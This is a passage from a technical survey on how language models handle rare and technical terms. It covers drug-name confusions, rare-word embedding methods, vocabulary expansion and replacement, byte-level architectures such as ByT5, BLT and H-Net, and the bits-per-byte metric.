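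Drugs whose names share an ending can work differently. Antazoline is an antihistamine, while naphazoline narrows blood vessels. When asked whether antazoline helps with allergic conjunctivitis, OLMo described it as a drug that narrows blood vessels and suggested antihistamines instead. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27, and a score above 1 means that nonsense stems with the same ending raised the probability of "Yes" more than the real name did. OLMo described the right drug for minocycline and zolpidem, whose affix scores were 0.21 and 0.13. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often such mix-ups occur.

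A model that correctly guesses a fictitious drug's class still makes an error if it goes on to describe the drug as real. Two annotators, one with medical training, checked 70 such answers claim by claim and found that 55 (78.6%) contained facts about real drugs. In 22 of these, every claim was traceable to real drugs, while the other 33 also included invented claims. The model often treated the fictitious name as another name for an existing medicine. A reader who looked up one of the claims might find it confirmed, but for a different drug.

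The models seldom mentioned that they were guessing from a drug name's ending, which would let a patient treat the answer as a guess. When the researchers asked for an explanation along with each multiple-choice answer, Meditron3 chose the definition that fits the ending for 42 of 70 fictitious drugs, but mentioned the ending in only two of those 42 answers. OLMo mentioned it in 12 of 26 such answers.

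Hedging was no more helpful for spotting fictitious drugs. Among open answers that accepted a drug as real, those about real drugs expressed some uncertainty slightly more often than those about fictitious ones. The rates were 5.0% and 1.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 28.3% and 27.1% for OLMo, and 41.9% and 33.6% for Meditron3.

Prompting the models to reason through the evidence before answering made them reject more of the fictitious and nonsense names, but also a few more of the real drugs.

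## Adding technical terms to a trained model's vocabulary

Developers can give a model a vector for a whole technical term, so that it doesn't have to infer the term's meaning from its parts. Finding a good vector is difficult because the model has only ever received the term split into subwords.

### Working out a vector from spelling and sentences

An early method, now mainly of historical interest, leaves the model unchanged and trains a second program to produce the missing embeddings. In attentive mimicking, which Schick and Schütze adapted for BERT, this program learns to reproduce the embeddings of words that already have good ones, using each word's spelling and some sentences that contain it. It can then use the same kinds of input to produce embeddings for words that have none.

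From the spelling, the program computes $v^{\text{form}}$, an average of learned vectors for the word's character n-grams, much as fastText does. From the sentences, it computes $v^{\text{context}}$, an average of the embeddings of the surrounding words. Sentences that resemble the word's other sentences count for more, on the theory that they are more likely to reveal its meaning. The program then combines the two:

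$$v_w = \alpha A\, v^{\text{context}} + (1-\alpha)\, v^{\text{form}}.$$

Here $A$ is a learned matrix, and $\alpha$ is a weight that depends on both vectors, so the balance between spelling and sentences can differ from word to word. Training minimises $\lVert e_w - v_w \rVert^2$, the squared distance between $v_w$ and the known embedding $e_w$.

BERT has embeddings for too few whole words to provide much practice. Schick and Schütze therefore made more with one-token approximation, which searches for the single vector that affects the neighbouring tokens in the same way as the word's pieces do. If $h_i^{\ell}(c, x)$ is the contextual representation of neighbour $i$ at layer $\ell$ when $x$ stands in context $c$, the search looks for

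$$\mathrm{OTA}(w) = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{c} \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \left\lVert h_i^{\ell}(c, \text{pieces of } w) - h_i^{\ell}(c, v) \right\rVert^2.$$

The method starts from a vector of zeros and adjusts it over 4,000 steps. BERT scored almost the same with the resulting vectors as with the original subword pieces.

Attentive mimicking ignores word order in the sentences. BERTRAM, the method that Schick and Schütze developed next, has BERT itself read them. For "washables", the input consists of the spelling vector, a colon, and a sentence with the word hidden, such as "other ___ such as trousers". The format imitates a dictionary entry. BERT computes a contextual representation $h_{\text{gap}}$ at the gap, and a learned matrix and offset turn it into an embedding:

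$$v_{w,C} = A\, h_{\text{gap}}\left(v^{\text{form}}, e_{:}, e_{t_1}, \dots, e_{t_m}\right) + b.$$

In this formula, $e_{:}$ is the embedding of the colon and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the tokens of sentence $C$. If there are several sentences, the final vector is a weighted sum of the results.

On WNLaMPro, the completion test described earlier, the smaller BERT's score on rare words rose from 0.112 to 0.251 with attentive mimicking and to 0.269 with BERTRAM. On medium-frequency words, it rose from 0.234 to 0.267 with attentive mimicking and to 0.367 with BERTRAM. BERTRAM's advantage is much larger on medium-frequency words, probably because more example sentences are available for them.

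The next table gives accuracy on the three classification tasks in which a program replaced key words with rare synonyms or misspellings. A La Carte, an earlier method, builds a vector from sentences alone.

| Input for the rare words | Built from | Entailment | News subject | Encyclopedia entry type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's own pieces | – | 50.5% | 56.5% | 49.3% |
| Mimick | Spelling | 37.2% | 45.3% | 36.5% |
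| A La Carte | Sentences | 44.6% | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Attentive mimicking | Both | 50.9% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| BERTRAM | Both | 53.3% | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| BERT's pieces, a slash, then BERTRAM's vector | Both | 56.4% | 62.9% | 65.7% |

Keeping the word's subword pieces and adding the new vector after a slash worked best. BERT's training text often uses a slash between two versions of the same word, so BERT can presumably draw on both the pieces and the vector.

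### Was the embedding at fault?

BERTRAM changes only the vectors for rare words in BERT, so BERT's layers can evidently use a good vector for a rare word. But BERTRAM builds each vector from sentences that contain the word, which also adds information about what the word means, so its results don't show that the old embeddings caused the failures.

The methods that use only one source help separate these explanations. Mimick, which sees only the spelling, did much worse than BERT's own pieces on all three tasks. A La Carte beat the pieces only on the encyclopedia entries. Both are simpler than BERTRAM, so their design may explain some of the shortfall. But one-token approximation, which gives a word a single vector that imitates its pieces, did no better than the pieces either, so giving a word one vector instead of four seems to help little unless the vector carries more information.

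BERT had probably read much of that information during training without learning enough from it. BERTRAM's sentences came from Wikipedia and a collection of books, and BERT had trained on the same kinds of text, with a larger version of Wikipedia. When Schick and Schütze also gave BERTRAM the unlabelled test texts, which added at most three sentences for over 90% of the rare words, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 74.2% on the encyclopedia entries and by 3.4 points on entailment, but fell slightly on news.

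Misspellings are different, because BERT already has plenty of information about chemistry and only needs a vector that connects "chepmistry" to it. They also make up nearly half of the rare entries in WNLaMPro. Weighted by the number of entries, they account for about 80% of attentive mimicking's gain on rare words. Without them, the average score would rise only from 0.195 to 0.248. In an ablation on a tenth of the whole test, attentive mimicking scored 0.253 with both spelling and sentences, 0.225 with spelling alone and 0.133 with sentences alone. The misspellings probably explain part of why spelling alone scored so well.

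Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2022) went further in *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost*, using spelling alone. Their method, LOVE, learns to place a corrupted word such as "mispelling" close to the embedding of "misspelling" and far from that of "dispelling". On film reviews with a 30% chance of typos, it raised BERT's accuracy from 78.9% to 83.7%, but on clean news text it lowered BERT's score for finding names from 91.2 to 89.9. When used without BERT to find gene names in biomedical text, LOVE scored lower than fastText on clean text (64.7 against 71.8) and higher on text with typos (63.8 against 53.4), which suggests that spelling helps with corrupted words but is a poor guide to unfamiliar technical terms.

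Better training of the model had an effect similar to BERTRAM's. The larger RoBERTa, which trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, scored 0.270 on the rare words of WNLaMPro without any repair, compared with 0.143 for the larger BERT. BERTRAM still raised RoBERTa's score to 0.306. But on a version of the entailment task with somewhat more common synonyms, it helped RoBERTa only with words that occurred fewer than 500 times in the sentence collection.

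### Teaching a frozen model one new word

A newer method freezes the whole model, adds one row to the embedding table and trains only that row, without needing a second program. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) as a way for people and models to share new concepts. Because no existing parameter changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

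*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Gemma 3 4B. Each new word had 2,100 training examples, each consisting of an ordinary question, the request "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and a response with some quality, such as being one sentence long. The new word's embedding started as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, and training adjusted it to make the desired response more probable and the model's usual response less probable.

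They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples each new word closed. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training responses for the word meaning one-sentence answers averaged 1.2. That word closed 98% of the gap. Seven such words closed 92% on average, although the one for long answers closed only 36%. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead worked far less well for Gemma.

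Gemma could often describe what it had learned. Replacing a new word in the prompt with Gemma's own description of it closed 83% of the gap on average. The descriptions sometimes included words a person would not have chosen. For one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym, and asking for a "lack answer" shortened its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

Gemma could already write brief or flattering answers, so the new row only had to trigger that behavior. The same is true of five harder concepts, which included answers full of words about islands. On four of them, the new word worked about as well as describing the concept in the prompt. A new drug is more difficult because the model has nothing stored about its dose or side effects. A single row would have to supply those facts, and Hewitt and colleagues did not test such a case. Their models also cannot write the new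 word, since it has no row in the output table. The trained rows sometimes became unusually long, so they had to add a penalty to correct this.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that training a single embedding row steered a model better than LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the layers. They used the same data and settings for both methods. Settings that suit a single row may not suit LoRA, so the result could differ if each method had its own best settings.

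### Adding entries and training on

For a whole field, developers usually add thousands of entries at once and then continue training on text from the field. They rank candidate strings by frequency in that text, add the most common ones to the tokenizer, and create a row for each in both the input and output tables. A common way to fill a row is to average the embeddings of the pieces that the old tokenizer produced:

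$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_{t_i}.$$

Llama's tokenizer splits "Osteoporosis" into "O", "ste", "opor" and "osis", so the new token's embedding is the average of those four pieces' embeddings. If embeddings had only two numbers, and the four were (1, 0), (3, 2), (5, 4) and (3, 6), the new one would be (3, 3). The average gives the almost meaningless "O" as much weight as "osis", which marks many diseases, and it does not depend on the order of the pieces. The model's layers had also learned to combine the old pieces but have not been trained on the new embedding, so the average is only a starting point for further training.

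Zhang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Pre-training for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tried this on technical-support documents, with random starting values instead of averages. Counting every occurrence, 19.8% of the words in these documents were missing from RoBERTa's vocabulary, compared with 8.1% in Wikipedia. They added 10,000 entries and compared the resulting model with one that received only further training. Both models had to find the answer to a user's question in a set of documents.

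| Version of RoBERTa | Score on answerable questions | Score on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| Trained further on support documents | 35.2 | 58.3 |
| Same, with 10,000 new entries | 36.9 | 58.5 |
| Same, with practice questions made from the documents | 39.7 | 59.0 |

Each row adds a step to the one above. The 1.7-point gain from the new entries is about as large as the standard deviation between repeated runs. In document ranking, a related task, the right document came first slightly more often with the new entries (59.6% against 59.3%) but was in the top five less often (79.0% against 80.8%). The practice questions, which used each document's problem description as the question and its solution as the answer, helped more on both tasks.

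Savings in tokens are much easier to demonstrate. In *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment*, Herold, Kozielski and colleagues (2025) added 30,000 entries to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that eBay had already trained on e-commerce text. On some tasks, the text then took 20% fewer tokens. The larger tables slow each step by only about 1%, so with 20% fewer tokens a server handled 21% more requests of 300 words and 29% more of 3,000 words. The gain is greater for longer requests because attention compares tokens with one another, so its computation grows faster than the number of tokens. The expected speed-up averaged 8% across all the e-commerce tasks.

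The model's answers did not improve. Average scores on the e-commerce tests went from 60.5 to 60.1 in English and from 47.9 to 47.6 in other languages. This was acceptable to Herold and colleagues, whose aim was to cut costs.

Summarisation tests more directly whether new entries help with difficult vocabulary. In *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*, Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 100 million tokens of medical text and, separately, of Indian court documents, with and without about 10,000 new entries. They tested the models by having them summarise documents with unusually many split words. An overlap score from 0 to 100 compares each summary with one written by a person.

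| Model and field | Tokens per word, old and new | Overlap, training only | Overlap, with new entries | Steps to best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 1.25, 1.09 | 26.29 | 26.68 | 7,500, then 3,500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 1.28, 1.12 | 25.96 | 26.11 | 8,000, then 3,500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 1.08, 1.01 | 24.83 | 24.89 | 10,000, then 6,500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, legal | 1.11, 1.05 | 25.16 | 23.60 | 10,500, then 6,500 |

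The models with new vocabulary entries needed 35% to 55% fewer training steps, and their summaries scored almost the same on overlap. Results were similar on two other test sets. Overall, the new entries increased overlap in 7 of 12 comparisons, but the largest change was a decrease, for Qwen on legal text.

Overlap scores fall when a summary uses a correct synonym, so they could miss a real improvement. Balde and colleagues also had a medical language model rate 100 of the medical summaries from 1 to 5. With the new entries, its average rating for faithfulness to the source rose from 3.48 to 3.84 for Llama and from 3.76 to 3.94 for Qwen, and its ratings for coherence rose more. This is the best sign that quality improved, though it comes from one automatic judge.

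They also report that the adapted models beat GPT-5-mini on overlap, and take this as a reason to adapt the vocabularies of larger models too. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because Llama beat GPT-5-mini on every test set after further training with its old vocabulary.

Adding tokens can't help when a field gives an existing word a new meaning. "Arm" already has a token, for example, but in a clinical trial it means a group of patients. Benamar, Grouin and colleagues (2022) studied French legal, medical and energy texts in *Evaluating Tokenizers Impact on OOVs Representation with Transformers Models* and found that the representations of such words were harder to improve than those of new terms. They suggest further training with carefully chosen settings and more examples.

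### Replacing the whole vocabulary

Developers sometimes want to replace a model's entire vocabulary, for instance to give an English-centred model one that suits many languages. Most of the new tokens may then have no obvious counterpart among the old ones. *TokAlign++* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats the two vocabularies as two languages and builds a dictionary between them.

They first need a vector for every token in each vocabulary. One way is to cut the same text with both tokenizers and learn vectors from which tokens occur near each other. The same ideas appear in both versions of the text, so a token and its counterpart keep similar company. A method for finding translations without a dictionary then lines up the two sets of vectors, and a score picks the closest old token $y$ for each new token $x$:

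$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x, y) = 2\cos(x, y) - r(x) - r(y).$$

Here $r$ is a token's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other vocabulary. Subtracting it stops a few tokens that are similar to almost everything from matching hundreds of others. Each new token gets a copy of its match's rows in the input and output tables, and tokens in both vocabularies keep their own rows. Training then updates only these tables for the first half and the whole model for the second.

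Li and colleagues gave Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 entries to Pythia, whose own vocabulary has about 50,000. The scores below are averages over six English tests for the version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Version of Pythia 2.8B | Average accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original vocabulary | 54.95% | – |
| Gemma's vocabulary, random starting values | 35.50% | 195 |
| Gemma's vocabulary, rows generated by a separate network | 51.75% | 856 |
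| Gemma's vocabulary, TokAlign++ | 53.91% | 39 |

The starting values clearly matter a lot when most of the vocabulary is new, but a technical field may not need a method as elaborate as TokAlign++. Li and colleagues did not compare it with averaging each new token's old pieces, and they cite earlier work in which simple averages did about as well as some more elaborate methods. They also tested it on languages and general knowledge, but not on any specialised field. Copying the row of the closest old token is also risky for technical terms. If the closest old token to "osteoporosis" were "arthritis", the model would at first treat the two diseases as the same.

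### The costs of changing a vocabulary

Training on new text can make a model worse at what it did before, which researchers call forgetting. After Li and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia on text in 15 languages, its average perplexity improved from 7.0 to 5.7, but its perplexity on English worsened from 13.1 to 14.6. Researchers usually guard against this by mixing general text into the training data. Half of the training text in the e-commerce study was general, and none of the model's scores on general tests fell by more than half a point.

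Adding entries can also create new under-trained tokens. A term that makes up one in a million tokens of a field's text occurs about 100 times in 100 million tokens, and a term ten times rarer occurs about ten times. In the translation experiment described earlier, words that occurred 60 times or fewer were translated better when split into pieces. Developers therefore add only frequent terms, and the rarest terms, which caused the most trouble, stay split. Zhang and colleagues stopped adding entries once their vocabulary covered 95% of the text.

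A generative model must also learn to generate the new tokens. Otherwise it may keep producing the old pieces, and the saving applies only to input text. Herold and colleagues found that their model preferred the new tokens for about 98% of words in texts of 15 words or more.

Changing the merge rules can also affect text outside the field. If the tokenizer applies the new merges first, they can break up old tokens used in other words. Herold and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles could then take more tokens as the vocabulary grew. They put the new merges last. The tokenizer then splits every text as before and joins some of the resulting tokens, so no text can need more tokens than it used to.

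Balde and colleagues limited how much the tables grew by reusing entries that were under-trained or that the tokenizer could never produce. They kept any entry that other tokens depend on, which left 1,528 reusable entries in Llama and 3,987 in Qwen. This cut the parameters added to Qwen's medical version from 79 million to 50 million.

Changing a model's vocabulary makes it incompatible with some of the data and tools built for the old one. Saved token numbers may refer to different strings, and a replacement table like GlitchPatch's needs rebuilding. The change also limits distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. The most detailed form of distillation trains the small model to match the large one's probability for every possible next token, so the two need the same vocabulary. Otherwise, the small model can learn only from the text the large one writes. In experiments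 by Li and colleagues, sharing a vocabulary with Qwen2 7B raised the average accuracy of a distilled one-billion-parameter Pythia from 49.9% to 54.0%.

### Training from scratch on a field's own text

Developers can avoid the problems of changing an existing model by training a new one from scratch with a vocabulary built for their field. PubMedBERT and SciBERT (an encoder for scientific papers) are the best-known early examples. This approach requires a full training run and enough text from the field to support it.

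Such models differ from general ones in both vocabulary and training text, so either or both could explain their better scores. The BioVocabBERT experiment described earlier kept the text fixed and changed the tokenizer, and the two encoders performed almost equally well. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse for French medical encoders, varying the training text for each trial model.

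The researchers, from the healthcare company Doctolib, sorted web pages by the share of their characters that belong to medical terms. They trained each trial model on 20 billion tokens and tested it on seven tasks, such as finding diseases and drugs in clinical text. Scores on each task run from 0 for the worst model to 100 for the best, so they exaggerate small differences.

| Medical web pages used for training | Score |
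|---|---|
| All | 45.0 |
| Pages with high educational quality | 59.2 |
| Pages with at least 10% medical terms | 78.3 |
| Pages that meet both conditions | 81.3 |

Text dense with technical terms gives the encoder more training on those terms. Huang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite pages for different readers and in different styles, so each term appeared in more varied contexts. In a second trial, training on a mixture of rewritten and selected pages gave a score of 81.6, compared with 57.2 for the original pages. This approach addresses under-training directly, without changing the tokenizer.

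The two finished DoctoBERT encoders have vocabularies of 32,000 and 50,000 entries learned from the selected medical pages. One had the best score on five of the seven public tasks. The other scored 79.4 on Doctolib's own clinical records, only slightly ahead of a general French encoder at 78.6. DrBERT, an earlier encoder trained on French medical text, scored 77.3.

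## Models that build word vectors from characters or bytes

With a vocabulary of any size, some terms are still split into subwords and some entries get too little training. A model can instead compute its input vectors from characters or bytes, so it does not need a separate learned vector for each subword. Common and rare words then share the same small set of learned parameters.

### From letters to a vector

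*CharacterBERT* (El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues, 2020) replaces BERT's embedding table with a small network that processes the characters of a whole word. The network looks up 16 numbers for each character, then applies filters along the word to detect patterns of one to seven characters. It keeps each filter's strongest response, and further layers turn these responses into one vector of 768 numbers, the same size as BERT's. A filter that learned to respond to "nephr" could do so in any word containing those letters, including a kidney term absent from the training text.

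The CharacterBERT paper compares the model with a BERT trained under the same conditions, first on general text and then on medical text. CharacterBERT scored about 2 points higher on identifying drug interactions, 1.5 on relations between chemicals and proteins, and 0.5 on two other medical tasks. It did worse at judging whether clinical sentences were similar, but that task had only 600 training examples and the scores varied a lot. BERT kept its general vocabulary throughout, so the results don't show that characters beat a medical vocabulary. Training on general text took 55 hours for CharacterBERT and 26.5 for BERT.

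*ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) feeds raw bytes into an almost standard network, so it needs embeddings for only 256 byte values. It is based on mT5, a subword model whose vocabulary tables take up 66% of the parameters in the base size. ByT5 uses these parameters for larger layers instead.

The drawback of using bytes is that sequences get longer. One mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average, so the same text takes up about four times as many positions in ByT5, and attention has about 17 times as many pairs of positions to compare. Because the researchers trained both models on the same number of positions, ByT5 processed only about a quarter as much text. On the GLUE tasks, the smallest ByT5 still scored 80.5 against mT5's 75.6, while the largest scored 90.1 against 90.7. Xue and colleagues think ByT5's larger layers explain the gain at small sizes, so the gain may have little to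 do with using bytes.

### One medical term in four models

"Choledocholithiasis" means stones in the bile duct. The table shows what each kind of model receives.

| Model | Input | Positions in the main network |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | cho-led-och-oli-thi-asi-s | 7 |
| Model with a medical subword vocabulary | choledoch-olithiasis | 2 |
| CharacterBERT | one vector computed from 19 letters | 1 |
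| ByT5 | 19 single bytes | 19 |

BERT's tokenizer splits "lith", the part of the word that means "stone", between "oli" and "thi". ByT5 receives "lith" as the same four bytes here and in "nephrolithiasis" (kidney stones), so training on one word can help with the other. Its byte embeddings are also well trained, because these letters are common in English text. But the embedding of a single letter such as "l" carries almost no meaning, so ByT5's layers have to build the word's meaning from 19 positions instead of seven. They can do this well only if the training text contained enough related words.

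### Grouping bytes by predictability

Later designs shorten the sequence before the expensive part of the computation. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, presented a Meta model, BLT, that groups bytes into patches of varying length. A small language model first estimates the probability $p(v)$ of each possible value $v$ of the next byte, given the bytes so far. The uncertainty of that prediction is its entropy:

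$$H = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(v) \log p(v).$$

A new patch begins when the entropy exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is a patch by itself because many letters could follow it. The next patch runs from the "e" to the end of the name because the rest is easy to predict. *KazByte* (2026), which adapts Qwen models to Kazakh, notes that rare characters also get their own patches. By the same rule, an unfamiliar drug name should form more patches than a familiar one, and so receive more computation.

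A small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into a vector, a large network processes the patches, and a small decoder predicts the next bytes. No patch has a vocabulary entry. BLT does keep some learned rows, however, because it adds vectors for short byte sequences to the embedding $x_i$ of each byte:

$$e_i = x_i + \sum_{n=3}^{8} E_n[\mathrm{hash}(\text{the } n \text{ bytes ending at } i)].$$

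The Byte Latent Transformer adds vectors for short byte sequences to each byte's embedding, much as fastText sums n-gram vectors. Pagnoni and colleagues found these vectors vital for matching the performance of subword models. A hash function assigns each sequence to one of a limited number of rows in an embedding table, so unrelated sequences can share a row. A rare sequence could therefore still get a row that has had little training, or one that mostly reflects a more common sequence.

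"Byte Latent Transformer: Patches Scale Better Than Tokens" compares an eight-billion-parameter Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) with a subword model that used Llama 3's design and tokenizer. Both models had the same training compute. BLT averaged 61.1% on seven tasks and the subword model 60.0%, although BLT used extra computation during the tests. When the text of a sentence-completion task was altered, for instance by dropping or repeating letters, BLT scored 64.3% and the subword model 56.9%. BLT scored 99.9% on spelling out words, and the subword model scored 1.1%.

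### Learning where to divide the text

BLT relies on a separate model to set its boundaries. H-Net, the design of Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns them together with everything else. An encoder computes a vector for each byte, and two learned matrices turn it into $q_t$ and $k_t$. The probability of a boundary before byte $t$ is

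$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\right).$$

$p_t$ ranges from 0, when the two vectors point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions, and a new chunk begins when it is 0.5 or higher. Ordinary training gets no gradient from this yes-or-no decision, so H-Net blends each uncertain chunk with the ones before it, which lets training adjust the boundaries gradually. An extra penalty steers the number of chunks towards a target.

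In the larger of two experiments, H-Net's chunks averaged 4.7 bytes, close to the 4.6-byte average for GPT-2's tokens. A version of H-Net that chunks the text twice averaged 58.2% on seven tasks, compared with 55.5% for a subword model with the same training text and compute. On altered text, it scored 40.9% and the subword model 32.3%, while guessing would give 25%. Most of that gain came on text with changed capitalisation. With everything in capitals, H-Net scored 61.7% and the subword model 43.0%, but with a tenth of the letters missing, the scores were 34.7% and 30.7%.

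Learned boundaries need not fall between meaningful parts of a word. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) compared H-Net's chunks with the roots and endings of words in 18 languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match was below 0.1 in every language. The models had only about three million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Hwang and colleagues found that H-Net with one round of chunking mostly places boundaries at spaces, so a technical term would usually form a single chunk, and the encoder would have to represent its parts within one vector.

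### Kronecker embeddings

A proposal from May 2026 keeps the subword tokenizer and changes only the lookup. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, computes each token's vector from which byte stands in which place. With 256 byte values and 32 places there are 8,192 combinations, and the code has one number for each. For a token with bytes $b_1, \dots, b_L$, it is

$$\kappa(b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}} \sum_{p=1}^{L} c_{b_p} \otimes u_p.$$

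Here $c_{b_p}$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the byte's value, and $u_p$ is a similar list marking its place. Their Kronecker product ($\otimes$) has a single 1 marking that combination of value and place. The code for "run" therefore has three non-zero numbers, one each for "r" in first place, "u" in second and "n" in third. One learned matrix then converts the code into a vector of the size the model needs.

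The matrix has a row for "r in first place", and every token that starts with "r" trains it. A rare token therefore has no input row of its own that could stay under-trained, though it still has its own vector in the output table. TIDE, by contrast, gives each token several more input rows of its own.

Tokens with similar spellings start with similar vectors. Before the learned matrix is applied, the similarity of two tokens is the number of positions where their bytes match, divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. The table shows this similarity for some misspellings, ordinary words and drug names, treating each as a single token.

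| Pair | Relation | Matching places | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate, seperate | misspelling | 7 | 0.88 |
| receive, recieve | misspelling | 5 | 0.71 |
| run, runs | inflection | 3 | 0.87 |
| compute, commute | unrelated words | 6 | 0.86 |
| hydroxyzine, hydralazine | unrelated drugs | 8 | 0.73 |
| penicillin, ampicillin | related antibiotics | 7 | 0.70 |
| amoxicillin, ampicillin | related antibiotics | 3 | 0.29 |

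The rule works well for a changed letter or an added ending. But it also puts hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, as close to hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, as "receive" is to its misspelling. Amoxicillin and ampicillin are closely related drugs, but one extra letter near the start of "amoxicillin" shifts the shared ending by one place, so most of the match disappears. A prefix also shifts the letters that follow, so "happy" and "unhappy" don't match in any position. Shravan acknowledges that pairs like "compute" and "commute" start out too close, and relies on the attention layers to separate them by context.

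The benefit for misspellings is also smaller than the table suggests, because the tokenizer stays the same. A tokenizer may keep "separate" whole but cut "seperate" into several pieces, and the codes for those pieces need not resemble the code for the correct word. Shravan tested two 124-million-parameter models on 110 prompts, with and without a typo. The most likely next token stayed the same for 55.5% of the prompts with Kronecker embeddings and 47.3% with ordinary ones, a difference of nine prompts.

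The Kronecker model's average prediction error on ordinary text was also 2.5% lower. However, only the ordinary model tied its input and output tables, so part of the improvement could come from keeping them separate.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

BLT, H-Net and ByT5 differ from subword models in their architecture as well as their input. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) isolated the tokenizer's effect by training 14 models with the same design, starting values, training corpus and number of training tokens. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting its embedding tables. Thirteen use existing tokenizers, such as those of GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and one reads bytes, as ByT5 does.

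The researchers wrote easy questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish that most of the models could answer, such as one about the capital of France. They then altered the text, for example with spelling and grammar mistakes, scanning errors, different word forms, missing accents, typing on a foreign keyboard and decorative Unicode letters. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy each model lost on some of the English tests, and on average across all the tests and languages.

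| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar mistakes | Changed word forms | LaTeX | Scientific notation and diagrams | Average, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 4% | 27% | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| TokenMonster | 8% | 23% | 21% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-2 | 7% | 25% | 24% | 35% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11% | 25% | 17% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 | 14% | 24% | 22% | 36% | 26% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 24% | 22% | 28% | 24% |

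The byte-level model lost the least of the 14 models on spelling and grammar mistakes, but did slightly worse than average on changed word forms, even though related forms share most of their bytes. TokenMonster, which has 32,000 English tokens, was the most robust overall. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest this is because it splits the same word more consistently, for instance with and without a space in front.

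Two of the tests concern technical text. One uses numbers and formulas written in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, and the other uses scientific notation and diagrams drawn with text characters. They draw on only 20 arithmetic and 44 science questions. The byte-level model did better than average on LaTeX and about average on the other test. Neither tests rare terminology, because the researchers chose questions the models could already answer.

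The byte-level model was also trained on much less text. The budget of 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text for this model and 471 gigabytes for the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the difference in text volume did not explain the differences in robustness.

### Why subwords remain standard

*Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, April 2026) states that state-of-the-art language models still rely almost exclusively on subword algorithms such as byte pair encoding. This may not hold for models released since. The largest byte-level model described here is the biggest ByT5, with 12.9 billion parameters.

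To find out why subwords work so well, Gigant and colleagues added their possible benefits one at a time to a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters. For the first 50,000 training steps, one version summed the embeddings of every four bytes, which let it process four times as much text with the same computation. It then switched to single bytes and soon overtook the ordinary byte-level model. Marking where each subword begins also helped, even when the researchers removed the marks for testing. Marking where each subword ends helped more while the marks were present, but only because those marks provided information about the next byte. For example, a space is likely after the end of a word.

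Adding about 70 million embedding parameters, as many as a table of 35,000 subwords would need, improved predictions only slightly. Having many learned embeddings therefore seems to matter less than processing more text and knowing where subwords begin. However, these results are for average text, and a particular term might benefit more from having its own embedding.

### The trouble with bits per byte

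Byte-level and subword models are hard to compare because they predict different units. Researchers usually convert both models' errors to bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* that this measure favours some tokenizers even when the models have learned nothing.

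An untrained model gives all $V$ entries in its vocabulary about the same probability, so each token costs $\log_2 V$ bits. If the tokenizer cuts $B$ bytes of text into $N$ tokens, the result is

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B} \log_2 V.$$

An untrained byte-level model, which has 256 possible values to choose from, scores 8 bits per byte. An untrained model with Llama 3's tokenizer scores about 3.6, because the tokenizer's 128,256 entries take about 17 bits per token and Gigant and colleagues measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token on educational web text. This score is lower because the tokenizer's vocabulary already reflects which strings are common. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest untrained score at a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries.

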